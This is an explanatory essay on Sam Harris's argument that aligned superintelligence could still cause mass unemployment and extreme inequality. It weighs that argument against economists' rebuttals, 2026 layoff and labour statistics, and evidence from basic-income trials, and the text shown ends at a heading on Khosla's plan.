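# Sam Harris on AI, job loss and universal basic income

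## Why Harris thinks AI that works perfectly could still cause a crisis

Sam Harris, an American writer and podcast host, argues that artificial intelligence could cause mass unemployment, extreme inequality and political conflict even if it never malfunctions and nobody misuses it. He shares the more common fears that advanced AI could escape human control or fall into the wrong hands, but since 2015 he has also warned that a society organised like today's United States would cope badly with a machine that did everything its owners asked. One much-discussed remedy is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every adult with no work requirement or means test.

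Harris has a degree in philosophy from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA, and his books deal with religion, morality and free will. He is not an economist, and he approaches economic questions through thought experiments and interviews. Harris (2021), for instance, discussed inequality and political instability in the United States with the sociologist Jack Goldstone. Harris's argument about AI is a chain of conditional claims, with no model of wages or estimate of how many jobs will be lost.

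The best-case argument is Harris's claim that even aligned superintelligence, with no accidents and no misuse, would cause an economic and political crisis. Aligned AI reliably does what the people who built or control it intend. The definition doesn't cover anyone else's interests, so an aligned machine can do what its owner intends and still financially ruin the owner's former employees. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than people at almost every intellectual task. Technological unemployment is the loss of work that occurs when machines replace labour faster than new paid work appears. Redistribution means moving income or wealth from some people to others through taxes, payments or shared ownership, and UBI is one form of it.

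### The argument before AI safety

Harris argued for redistribution before he turned to AI. In *A New Year's Resolution for the Rich* (2010), he complained that nobody had asked prosperous Americans like himself for any sacrifice during the worst recession in living memory. By his figures, the bottom 40 percent of Americans owned 0.3 percent of the country's wealth. He based his case for sharing wealth mostly on luck, arguing that people don't choose their genes, their country of birth or even their capacity for effort, so nobody fully earns what follows from them. He mentioned machines only briefly. As better machines and offshoring eliminate boring and dangerous jobs, he wrote, people need more education to move into more interesting ones, and only the wealthy can pay for it. He therefore claimed that "everyone must favor the 'redistribution of wealth' at some point."

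In that version, machines move workers into better jobs. In a follow-up essay of August 2011, "How Rich Is Too Rich?", Harris imagined machines leaving them with no work at all. Appel reprinted the central passage in *The Future Of Wealth*. Harris wrote that not every breakthrough creates new jobs, and that the ultimate labour-saving device might actually remove the need for labour. He pictured a future Google of robotics or nanotechnology that puts tens of millions of people out of work, and one person who amasses more than everyone else on the Forbes 400 list combined. He asked how many Republicans who had vowed not to raise taxes on billionaires would want to live in a country where one person had a trillion dollars and 30 percent of workers had no job. If none would, he argued, then everyone already favours redistribution, and "they just haven't been forced to admit it." He soon added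 a note inviting economists to find the flaw in his argument.

Philosophers often test a principle that its holders treat as absolute by applying it to an extreme case and seeing whether they still accept it. This can show that the principle has a limit, but not where the limit lies or that the United States had reached it in 2011. Even the extreme case may not make people give up the principle, because someone may dread living in that country and still think that taxing the trillionaire is theft, or that private giving is the proper cure.

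Free-market critics objected to a different passage, in which Harris asked how much one person may keep and worried that the very rich could grow their own vegetables and invest their money in China. Forrester (2018), in *Harris on Hoarding*, replied that if someone buries a billion dollars in the backyard, prices adjust, and that real billionaires invest their money anyway. The blog post *Sam Harris' Comments on Inequality* (2011) adds that investment in China would raise Chinese wages. These are fair answers to the worry about money sitting idle or leaving the country, but they don't address the problem of the labour-saving device, because lower prices help only people with some money to spend, and investment in machines that need no workers raises nobody's wages.

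Half of the 2011 picture has since come true. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What Elon Musk's trillion means in real terms* that the stock-market debut of SpaceX in June 2026 made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire, with a fortune that Forbes put at $1.1 trillion. Unemployment was nowhere near 30 percent. Grantham-Philips also calculated that $1 trillion, split among everyone on Earth, comes to about $122 each. A single payment of $122 would not replace anyone's wages, so any lasting answer to mass unemployment would have to draw on what the machines produce each year.

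### The best case, step by step

In 2015, Harris connected this older worry to superintelligence. In a recorded talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled a conference where people working on AI safety had conceded that five to ten years could bring "rather alarming progress." He then wrote *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* for Edge.org, which had asked public intellectuals about machines that think. He argued there that no law of economics guarantees people jobs whatever the technology. A year later he made the argument to a much larger audience in a TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, and he was still restating it in December 2025.

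Most of Harris's talk is about losing control of AI. He thinks superintelligence will arrive if intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, people keep improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. For a few minutes, though, he sets the control problem aside and imagines that engineers get the design right the first time and the system "behaves exactly as intended."

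Such a system could design a machine that builds other machines, and those could do any physical work, powered by sunlight, for roughly the cost of raw materials. If people had to assemble each robot, robot-making would be a large new source of jobs, but when machines build the robots, the price no longer includes human labour. People would also lose most intellectual work, because the system would be better at it. That removes the option Harris described in 2010, when he expected better-educated workers to move on to more interesting things.

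Harris expects AI that works perfectly to cause unprecedented inequality and unemployment "under our current economic and political order," in which most adults work for a living. He jokes that people would be free to throw Frisbees and give each other massages, and that the whole world could resemble the Burning Man festival. But unless people immediately used the new wealth to benefit everyone, he says, a few trillionaires would appear on the covers of business magazines while the rest of the world would be "free to starve."

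Harris also asks how the Russian or Chinese government would react to hearing that a Silicon Valley company was about to switch on a machine that could wage war with unprecedented power. He calls this a winner-take-all situation and thinks mere rumours of such a machine could make the species "go berserk." Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, wrote that states would have an incentive to build the machine first or attack whoever was about to.

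Harris says electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a system no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT should think a million times faster than the team does. In one week, it would do a million weeks of the team's work, or about 19,200 years, which he rounds to 20,000. By the same calculation, he puts a six-month lead at 500,000 years.

Harris's multiplication is correct, but the speed he starts from is doubtful. We can't tell how long a thought takes from a circuit's switching speed, since one thought may need any number of switchings. A fast mind also has to wait for experiments, mines and factories that run at ordinary speed. And the lead shrinks in relative terms once a rival starts its own machine. If the rival starts six months late, then after another six months the leader has done a million years of work and the rival half a million.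 Still, Harris's arms race doesn't depend on the figure being right, only on governments believing that a short lead might be decisive. The economic half of the argument doesn't depend on speed, since software that works at a bookkeeper's pace will take the bookkeeper's job if it costs less.

### What the argument needs

The economic half of the talk rests on three premises: machines replace nearly all labour cheaply, few people own the machines, and nobody shares the proceeds in time. Harris argues for the first and mostly takes the second for granted. He states the third as a condition, so the talk is less of a prediction than it sounds and describes what follows if nobody acts.

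If the first premise is false, and people remain better or cheaper than machines at a good share of tasks, most people could still sell their labor. Mass unemployment wouldn't follow, even if owners of AI made enormous fortunes. Musk's trillion dollars roughly fits this scenario.

If AI eliminated just as many jobs but every household owned a decent share of the machines, people who lost their jobs would still have an income, because the profits would reach them as dividends. Neither destitution nor extreme inequality would follow. People would have to work out what to do all day, and Harris's Burning Man joke would be a fair forecast.

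If ownership stays concentrated but the owners share the proceeds with everyone through taxes or gifts, people will still be unemployed, and there may still be a large gap in wealth and power between owners and everyone else. People won't starve, provided the money reaches them before their savings run out. It could come too late if the necessary law takes years to pass.

Sharing the wealth from AI would not prevent the arms race, because a country that shared it perfectly would frighten its rivals just as much as one that didn't. A basic income therefore addresses at most one of the two crises in Harris's "best case".

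The first two premises also conflict, at least in the 2011 version, where one person holds the crucial patents. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, sets his graduate students a question in which someone patents a perfect substitute for human labour that costs nothing to copy. In his answer, which the blog post *Bryan Caplan on the economics of Star Trek replicators* reproduces, the patent holder limits supply to keep the price up, so human wages fall but not to zero. By the same logic, wages collapse only when the patent lapses and competitors enter the market, which also ends the monopoly profit. Harris could reply that a handful of firms could own the land, mines and power stations that the machines need and stay rich without patents, but he doesn't spell this out in the talk.

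### Would anyone starve?

Caplan also published a direct challenge to the idea behind "free to starve," though he wasn't answering Harris. In May 2011, three months before the trillionaire essay, he posted on Econlib (2011) a forecast he had discussed with fellow economist Robin Hanson. He expected intelligent machines to be cheap, near-perfect substitutes for people, so wages for both would sink to subsistence. Humans would still live well because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots," after Julian Simon, the economist of growing abundance, and Thomas Malthus, who thought population growth would hold most people near bare survival. The journalist Matt Yglesias, in ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*, pointed out that this meant plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, which was Marx's forecast,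 and he thought Marx's remedy would suit it.

Caplan (2011) disagreed in *Robots of the Future*. He wrote that in an ultra-productive world, people with only their labour would be poor, but people with even token assets would be rich, and "a slight charitable impulse" among the better-off would take care of everyone else. He would abolish the welfare state as obsolete. Caplan thus accepts almost all of Harris's first premise but disputes the other two.

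Harris's figures from 2010 allow a rough test of the token-assets claim. Suppose all income goes to owners, in proportion to what they own. If 40 percent of the population holds 0.3 percent of the wealth, its members receive on average 0.75 percent of the mean income (0.3 divided by 40). Output per person would have to grow about 133-fold before they lived as well as the average American does now. Machines that build machines could conceivably produce that much growth eventually, but not in the first year, and wages could fall well before then. The average also includes people who own nothing or are in debt, and no growth rate would help them. Other poor households may own little more than a used car, which wouldn't earn them any income even if robots became more productive.

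In theory, charity would work better. If the economy were a hundred times its present size, one percent of output would equal everything the world now produces, so owners who gave away that one percent could give everyone today's average income. Given this, Harris's phrase looks exaggerated. If goods cost little more than their raw materials, the people who own the machines could feed everybody for almost nothing, and mass starvation would happen only if they were almost totally indifferent or order broke down.

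Raw materials and land are a problem because machines can't cheaply make more of them. In a comment on Caplan's Econlib post, a reader called Vladimir objected that rents would soar, and that people need somewhere to live even if food is free. Another reader answered that taller buildings and settlements at sea could hold rents down, and that humanity is a long way from running out of land. Khoth, a commenter on the earlier post, raised what is probably the harder problem, which is that competition would push wages down to the cost of running a robot, and that may be less than a person needs to survive. Someone with no assets could then find work and still not earn enough to live on.

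Harris first proposed charity. In 2010 he wanted Bill Gates and Warren Buffett to raise a trillion dollars in voluntary gifts, and suggested that billionaires give 25 percent of their wealth and families worth more than $5 million give 5 percent. He admired the pledge the two men had already organised but called it insufficient, because most of the money would sit in trusts and endowments for decades. Ten years later, in a podcast episode quoted in RealClearPolicy's *Do the Rich 'Sacrifice' Enough Via Philanthropy?* (2020), he still called philanthropy "ethically virtuous and necessary." According to Philanthropy Daily, in the same episode he endorsed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of the richest 5 percent of households, proposed by his guest, the Yale law professor Daniel Markovits.

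Caplan's optimism depends on who holds the assets when wages collapse. His point that humans will own the robots would hold even if one man owned them all. One of his readers thought mutual funds and retirement accounts had already made the average person an owner, but that leaves out everyone who has neither. Those people would depend on gifts. In his case against socialism, Caplan warned that owners would resist expropriation and that a forced transition could end with robots reprogrammed for civil war. If he is right, people who own nothing would have no means of making the owners share. Harris imagined the same balance of force in his 2015 essay, where even a benign machine leaves humanity slipping back towards a state of nature, "policed by drones."

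## Whether AI would destroy jobs faster than new ones appear

In the note he added to his trillionaire essay in August 2011, Harris asked whether any economist could rule out the possibility that breakthroughs in robotics or nanotechnology would eliminate millions of jobs very quickly and cause serious unemployment. He claimed only that this was possible, not that it was likely in the near term. Many readers had written to tell him that the computer created new industries and jobs. He agreed, but saw no guarantee that vastly more powerful machines would do the same.

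In *Individuals Have Unlimited Wants and Desires and That Prevents Persistent Unemployment* (19 August 2011), the economist Mark Perry replied that an economy can't run out of work for long, because resources are scarce and people's wants are unlimited. His evidence was farming, which employed 90 percent of Americans in 1790 and under 2 percent by 2011. Tractors, combines and milking machines replaced nearly all of that work, and the people who would have done it found jobs in factories, hospitals, schools and shops.

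One of Perry's readers pointed out that Harris had asked about jobs that disappear "very quickly", while Perry had replied about persistent unemployment. In an update, Perry said that if farm machinery did eliminate millions of jobs quickly, the unemployment didn't last. By his figures, farming's share of employment fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year on average, slowly enough that much of the change could happen as farmers' children chose other work. A faster change would displace people in mid-career. Another reader wondered whether the Great Depression was partly a delayed adjustment to the move from farms to industry. If it was, unemployment that economists call temporary can last for years.

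A third reader doubted that wants are unlimited, since people have only so many hours in which to consume. Even if Perry is right that they are, unlimited wants guarantee demand for output, such as better medicine or bigger houses, but guarantee well-paid work for people only if people are a competitive way of producing some of it. Americans wanted more transport as the twentieth century went on, yet horses supplied less of it. People are far more versatile than horses, so displaced farm workers could move to jobs that a tractor couldn't do. Farming is good evidence about what happens when machines take over one kind of work and leave the rest to people.

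### Jobs "canceled for all time"

In *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, Sam Harris (2026) talked to Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), Tristan Harris criticizes the farming example. He says a tractor didn't automate finance, marketing, consulting and programming all at once, but general AI will automate all mental work at roughly the same time, with somewhat faster progress in fields like programming. He adds that displaced workers can retrain, but AI will be learning their new occupation too, and probably faster. He mentions people in Los Angeles who earn money by folding laundry with a camera on their heads so that robots can learn from the footage.

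He also thinks AI companies have to aim to replace workers. Neither $20 subscriptions nor advertising could repay the money they have raised, he argues, so they need to take over what he calls the $50 trillion labour economy. Even if he is right about what investors are hoping for, the machines may not turn out to be good enough.

There is some evidence for his claim about breadth. BIEN's *UBI was already justified* (2026), an article from a network that campaigns for basic income, cites the AI company Anthropic's finding that people have used its model Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49 percent of jobs, up from 36 percent in early 2025. Tractors were never used in half of all occupations. But using AI for a quarter of a job's tasks is far from replacing the worker.

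Sam Harris argues that even in the best case, artificial general intelligence will be unlike any other technology, because intelligence is "the basis of everything else we do." He says people would keep only the work that others value because a human did it, such as music, novels, stage plays and professional basketball. He puts this at 1 percent of employment. Tristan Harris had named nursing as a job that people would want to keep human, but Sam Harris isn't sure that even nurses would last. He says other jobs will be "canceled for all time," just as no person will ever again play chess better than the machine.

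The 1 percent figure is a guess. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards puts the American workforce at 170 million, so 1 percent would be 1.7 million jobs. The true number depends on how often customers would pay extra for a person. If most parents insist on human teachers and most patients on human nurses, the number is many times larger. It could also grow, because people who spend less on machine-made goods have more to spend on things only humans can supply.

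### Andreessen's case against job loss

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who co-founded Netscape, argued in a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, that the fear that AI will destroy jobs rests on the lump-of-labour fallacy. This is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that people lose whatever machines take. He argued that when machines make goods cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, and firms hire people to produce them. He said wages rise as well, because employers pay workers according to what they add, and workers with better tools add more. He recalled two recent panics, over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, and wrote that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

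Andreessen also considered the extreme case, in which machines replace all existing human labour. He wrote that prices would drop to almost nothing, demand would surge, and entrepreneurs would employ "as many people and AI as they could" to meet it. If AI then took the new jobs too, he argued, the cycle would repeat and everyone would get even richer.

Harris's argument doesn't depend on the lump-of-labour fallacy, because he can accept that the amount of work will grow forever and still expect machines to do the new work. Andreessen never explains why entrepreneurs would hire people for new jobs that AI can do better and more cheaply from the start. Lower prices also help only people who still have money to spend.

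His point about wages has a similar problem. Employers pay for what an additional worker adds. A better tool usually raises that amount, but a machine that can do the entire job limits wages, since no employer will knowingly pay a person more than the machine costs for the same result.

Andreessen also argued that even if AI took all the jobs, its owners would make the most money by selling it to everyone on Earth, so customers would capture most of the value. He compared this to Tesla, which started with an expensive sports car and used the proceeds to develop cheaper models. Companies do offer powerful AI to the public at low prices or for free. But a cheap tool provides an income only if somebody will pay for what its user makes with it, and potential buyers can use the same tool themselves.

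Later that month, Harris and Andreessen debated AI on Harris's podcast. *Debating the Future of AI* (Harris, 2023) lists economic inequality among the topics. Andreessen still believes that AI will expand human capability rather than replace it, a view he discussed in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026).

### A job at ten cents an hour

Economists have a stronger reply, which applies even if machines are better than people at everything. Most bookkeepers aren't the best at their job, but they still have work because the best one can't do everybody's books. The English economist David Ricardo made the general point about trade between countries in 1817. According to this principle, called comparative advantage, two parties can both gain if each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least, even when one of them is better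 at all of it.

Suppose an hour of computing costs $2 and produces either 100 memos or 20 lesson plans, while a person can produce one memo or one lesson plan in an hour. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to make one lesson plan, it could write five memos, while the person could write only one. So the person should make lesson plans. Each one frees three minutes of computing time, enough for the machine to write five more memos.

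Those five memos are worth 10 cents, because the machine makes memos for 2 cents apiece. It also makes lesson plans for 10 cents apiece, so nobody has a reason to pay the person more than 10 cents for an hour's work. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would earn at most $200. Comparative advantage therefore secures a job that doesn't pay a living wage. In practice it might not secure even that, since finding the worker and checking the lesson plans could easily cost an employer more than 10 cents.

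How bad this is depends mostly on the price of computing. In the example, the highest possible wage is one-twentieth of the price of a computing hour, so if computing cost $200 an hour, the person could earn up to $10. Computing could cost that much if chips, electricity or land were scarce and customers kept finding new uses for the machines. In that case, Perry's unlimited wants would help workers by raising the price of computing. But if the self-building machines in Harris's best case brought that price down to 20 cents an hour, the highest possible wage would fall to a penny.

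A low wage would also buy more if machines made most things cheap. The person in the example could write only one memo in an hour, but can trade an hour's work for five. Rent might still be unaffordable, because land would stay scarce.

### Layoffs and unemployment in 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*) and 4.3 percent in May, according to BIEN.

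The rest of the November report was weaker. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. The labour force had shrunk by a million over the year. The official rate counts only people looking for work, so it misses anyone who has given up. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent.

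Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, nevertheless called the report "awesomely strong". He argues that employers have trouble adding jobs because almost everyone who wants a job already has one. His explanation is less convincing because pay is not rising faster than prices. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation, which could explain it without AI.

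Layoff announcements look more dramatic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US-based employers announce and the reasons they give. According to its *Challenger Report* (2026), employers announced 97,006 cuts in May 2026 and attributed 38,579 of them, or 40 percent, to AI, up from 7 percent in January. By the end of May, employers had blamed AI for 87,714 cuts in 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025.

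The Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026), in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, reports that the firm counted 142,393 announced job cuts linked to AI from January through November. That is about a fifth of all announced cuts, but fewer than one American worker in a thousand. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced cuts in total over the same eleven months, 41 percent below 2025, although large cuts to the federal workforce had raised the 2025 total.

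The monthly AI figures vary too much to be a good measure of what the technology can do. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. October's count was therefore at most about 1,300, or 3 percent of that month's cuts, compared with 40 percent in May. The count depends heavily on when a few large companies announce their plans, some of which reach years ahead. For example, Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. The spread to new industries may matter more than the total. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says that consumer products makers and insurers are now citing AI, not just technology companies.

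Employers' explanations are weak evidence. Edwards says a company may not know why it is cutting staff. It may expect to need fewer people because of AI, but it may also have hired too many during the pandemic and be nervous about the economy. It then cites AI in the press release because shareholders like to hear it. BIEN concedes that AI is a convenient excuse for ordinary cost-cutting, but finds the excuse revealing because it works only if investors and workers already believe that AI can change how a firm operates. Layoff counts can also understate the effect of AI, because they leave out jobs that firms never create.

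### Exposed occupations and young workers

Comparing occupations avoids relying on what employers choose to say. Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI can do or assist with many of its tasks. In May 2026, as Platformer notes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employment in 18 exposed occupations had fallen by 0.2 percent, while employment elsewhere had risen by 0.8 percent. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment in the most exposed sectors had fallen by about 1 percent since late 2022. Workers under 25 suffered most, mainly because firms weren't creating entry-level jobs.

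Anthropic's own research, as BIEN describes it, found no clear effect on unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but it found tentative signs that people aged 22 to 25 were entering those occupations at lower rates. A young person who can't get a first job as a programmer and works in a shop instead doesn't raise the unemployment rate.

Edwards finds the comparison of occupations "illustrative, but not definitive". She thinks the weak labour market could explain almost everything happening to young workers, with AI responsible for some of it. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in the spring of 2022, and by her account the labour market peaked about three months later, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. When many people compete for few openings, employers can demand experience or extra qualifications for the same job, and beginners lose out. Higher rates also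 hurt companies that depend on investors' money, and many exposed jobs are in such companies.

Interest rates could plausibly explain the gaps, which are small enough for rates to have caused. If that explanation is right, entry-level hiring in exposed occupations would recover when rates fell. AI would become the better explanation if hiring didn't recover.

### Edwards against the "idle class"

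Edwards believes AI is already destroying some jobs and creating others, but she rejects the idea of a permanently unemployed "idle class", a phrase she associates with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. She calls the idea "borderline absurd" and thinks people in the technology industry are too quick to dismiss other people's ability to adapt.

Suppose a firm that used to employ 200 people needs only 20. The other 180 will look for work, she says, and the vast majority will find it, since a typical spell of unemployment lasts less than three months. The same thing happened as factories needed fewer people to make shoes. A small group will stay unemployed for a long time, and that group could grow. But too few of America's 170 million workers are in occupations exposed to AI for a slump there to cause the catastrophe that technology executives describe.

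She also points to the pandemic. In the spring of 2020, 22.5 million people lost their jobs, including half of all leisure and hospitality workers within three weeks. She doubts that AI could ever match that in a single month. The labour market recovered, although it took three years and a lot of public money.

The comparison has a weakness. Restaurants hired again when their customers came back because they still needed people to wait tables, but a company that replaces its accountants with software has no such reason to rehire them. Edwards would answer that demand elsewhere in the economy can create work for the accountants, and for today's AI she is probably right. Her point about the small number of exposed workers also concerns today's AI, while Harris is talking about machines that could do the other jobs too. Edwards admits that she can imagine an idle class, but says "a lot has to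 go wrong" first. They differ mainly over how capable and how cheap AI will become.

Employment statistics can't settle that, because strong employment now is compatible with job losses later. James Manyika of Google, another of Platformer's guests, said that automating a task is much easier than automating a job. If a job consists of ten one-hour tasks and AI does nine of them almost instantly, the worker can finish ten times as much in a day. As long as demand keeps up, she may well earn more, because nothing gets finished without her. Once AI can do the tenth task, her employer will pay her no more than the machine costs. Until then, the statistics would look just as Andreessen predicts.

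A 4 percent unemployment rate shows that mass unemployment has not yet arrived, but it is much weaker evidence against Vinod Khosla's forecast. StationLM's *Making Sense with Sam Harris* quotes Khosla, an investor, as expecting perhaps 50 percent unemployment or underemployment by about 2035 if markets take their course. A more useful early sign would be what happens to people who lose jobs exposed to AI. If they keep finding work in other fields at similar pay, AI is still affecting employment as the tractor did. Tristan Harris's objection to the farming example will look much stronger if they retrain and find that employers in their new fields have stopped hiring too.

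## How a basic income would work and what trials have found

Harris asked guests about UBI more than a year before he interviewed Andrew Yang, the politician who made it famous in the United States. In 2017 he raised it with the political scientist Charles Murray, who wanted to replace the welfare state with cash payments. According to BIEN's *Sam Harris and Charles Murray discuss Universal Basic Income*, Harris called UBI "a possible remedy for the increasing role automation is playing" and asked whether it would give people the wrong incentives.

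Murray's answer was to delay when people start paying the money back. If the government withdraws a benefit as soon as someone starts earning, a job may hardly raise their income. Under his plan, people would keep the full payment of about $12,000 a year until they earned $30,000 on their own, and only then pay a small surtax. By then they would be living on $42,000, and he thought few would quit to live on $12,000. He admitted that some people would still work less. His plan also depends on jobs that pay $30,000, which may not exist if Harris is right about where AI is heading.

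### The Freedom Dividend

Yang, an entrepreneur, discussed the arguments for and against UBI with Harris in *Universal Basic Income* (2018), while seeking the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. His main proposal, the Freedom Dividend, would pay every American adult $1,000 a month. Yang argued that the money would make people healthier, less stressed and better educated, though it wouldn't replace a job. Many of his early supporters discovered him through Harris's podcast, but Harris's own statements about UBI have been more cautious than Yang's.

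In Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), Yang proposed paying for a basic income with a value-added tax (VAT) of 10 percent, half the European average. Under a VAT, each company charges tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it paid on its supplies, so the total comes to 10 percent of the final price. Yang preferred this to taxing income because technology companies are good at reporting profits abroad, and there are no driver's wages to tax when a truck drives itself.

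Shoppers would probably bear most of the cost. If prices rose by the full 10 percent, someone who spends $30,000 a year on taxed goods would pay $3,000 in tax, receive the $12,000 dividend and come out $9,000 ahead. Someone who spends $120,000 would break even, and someone who spends $10 million would pay $1 million and receive the same $12,000.

That is roughly why Yang doesn't mind sending cheques to billionaires. He returned to the subject during the pandemic, in *A Conversation with Andrew Yang* (2020). According to Summify, a podcast-summary site, he complained that the government was using tax returns to distribute relief and so missed millions of poor people who don't file them. If everyone is paid, nobody has to work out who qualifies, and a sensible tax system can recover the money from Jeff Bezos later.

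The simple sum overstates what the poorest Americans would gain, because Yang would make people choose between the dividend and many of their existing benefits. Someone who receives $700 a month in benefits and switches gains $300 a month, or $3,600 a year. If she spends $20,000 a year on taxed goods, the VAT takes $2,000 of that gain. Someone who receives $1,200 a month in benefits would keep them, get no dividend and still pay the tax. She would be $2,000 a year worse off unless her benefits rose with prices.

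This is a common problem with using UBI to replace welfare. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) cite research on this by Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein. Compared with existing programmes, a UBI would direct much more of the money to households with no children, elderly or disabled members, and more to middle-income households rather than poor ones. Avoiding cuts for current recipients would require a very large increase in total spending.

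Yang put the gross cost of his plan at about $2 trillion a year, but paying $12,000 to each of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States in 2018 would have cost about $3 trillion. He expected the VAT to raise $700 billion to $800 billion and counted another $500 billion from existing spending on overlapping benefits. Together these would cover a little over 60 percent of his estimate, but only about 40 percent of the $3 trillion.

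A VAT that raises $750 billion collects an average of $3,000 per adult, which is what the person who spends $30,000 in the example pays. Her $9,000 gain is therefore also the average funding gap per adult. Savings on existing benefits would cover at most $2,000 of that, leaving at least $7,000 per adult, or about $1.75 trillion a year, to fund from other sources.

Yang hoped that economic growth would fund much of the dividend. His interviewer cited an estimate by the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank, that UBI could enlarge the economy by $2.5 trillion by 2025. Yang reckoned that the government collects a quarter of any growth, which would give it $625 billion. But for its high growth figure, the institute assumed that the government would borrow the money. If people pay for the dividend through higher prices, they have less to spend and the economy grows less. Yang also expected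 to save hundreds of billions on emergency rooms, prisons and homelessness, which is a large saving to expect from payments of $1,000 a month.

A 20 percent VAT could fund a more modest version. It would raise about $6,000 per adult if spending didn't change, enough for $500 a month. The average spender would pay $6,000 in tax and receive the same amount, while people who spent less would gain at the expense of those who spent more. Any UBI funded entirely by current taxes can move money towards people who have little, but it can't make the average person richer.

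### What cash trials have found

By December 2025, Harris wasn't sure that UBI was the right remedy even for an economy transformed by AI. In Making Sense's *More From Sam* (2025), he described the research on UBI's practical, psychological and social effects as "somewhat ambiguous still." He added that researchers had studied it in societies where AI hadn't yet forced these changes on everyone. He also complained that Americans couldn't agree on the ethics of UBI, partly because many think people should get their meaning from work.

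The largest recent American trial had ambiguous results. The non-profit OpenResearch, funded partly by Sam Altman, gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so any large difference between the groups was probably due to the larger payments.

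*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, found that people who received $1,000 a month were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients' incomes, excluding the transfers, were about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. They received $11,400 a year more in transfers, so each extra dollar reduced their other income by about 13 cents. A later version of the paper put the drop in income nearer $2,000 a year.

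These effects contradict Yang's claim that income support reduces working hours only slightly, and only among young mothers and teenagers, but they are far too small to support the fear that people would stop working. The money also reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year, though these gains had faded by the second. Recipients had more time to look for work but didn't end up in noticeably better jobs.

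A smaller German trial had better results. Its organisers paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years, and in 2025 researchers reported that recipients still worked about 40 hours a week, as the comparison group did. They also reported lasting improvements in recipients' mental health and satisfaction with life. But the recipients were all aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, and there were so few of them that the trial could easily have missed a drop in working hours as small as the American one.

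Both trials told people that the money would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason not to leave a career. The charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial in western Kenya. It gave adults in one group of villages about $500 at once, paid those in a second group roughly the same total in monthly instalments over a couple of years, and promised those in a third about $22 a month for 12 years. Whole villages received the money, so researchers could also see what happened to local businesses when residents had more to spend.

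In early results published in 2023, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found no overall fall in how much people worked, though many moved from wage labour to self-employment. The lump sum did more for business and income than the short series of payments. People promised 12 years of monthly payments also did well, partly because they pooled the money in savings clubs and took turns collecting the pot. A long guarantee evidently lets people plan in a way that a short one doesn't, so a three-year trial may miss some of the benefits of a permanent UBI as well as some of the drawbacks.

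Still, results from a poor village where $500 can start a shop may not apply to Los Angeles. The closest American example of a permanent, universal payment is in Alaska, which has shared its oil wealth with residents since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend didn't reduce overall employment, although part-time work increased. They suggested that recipients' spending created enough local jobs to offset any reduction in willingness to work. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, so the effect of paying that much every month is hard to predict.

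Harris's caveat is right, but it affects some results more than others. The finding that people work a little less would hardly matter if there weren't enough jobs anyway. Dynan and colleagues similarly argue that in an economy with a permanent shortage of jobs, policymakers may not mind if some people stop looking for work. A drop in working hours is therefore weak evidence against UBI in Harris's best case.

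The encouraging results are just as hard to apply to Harris's best case. Most recipients in the American and German trials also earned wages, which the payment supplemented. In Harris's best case, the payment might be their entire income. Someone who sleeps better with an extra $1,000 might sleep much worse if that were her only income. Recipients also lived among people with jobs, and nobody knows whether they would feel better or worse about not working if their neighbours weren't working either.

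Trials of this kind also leave out the tax that would fund a national basic income. Donors funded OpenResearch's payments, and its thousand recipients, spread over two states, were too few to push up rents. If every tenant in a city received $1,000 a month, landlords could charge more wherever housing was scarce. Trials can show how people spend the money and whether a payment system works, but not whether a country could afford to replace most of its wages.

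### Khosla's plan for a world without jobs

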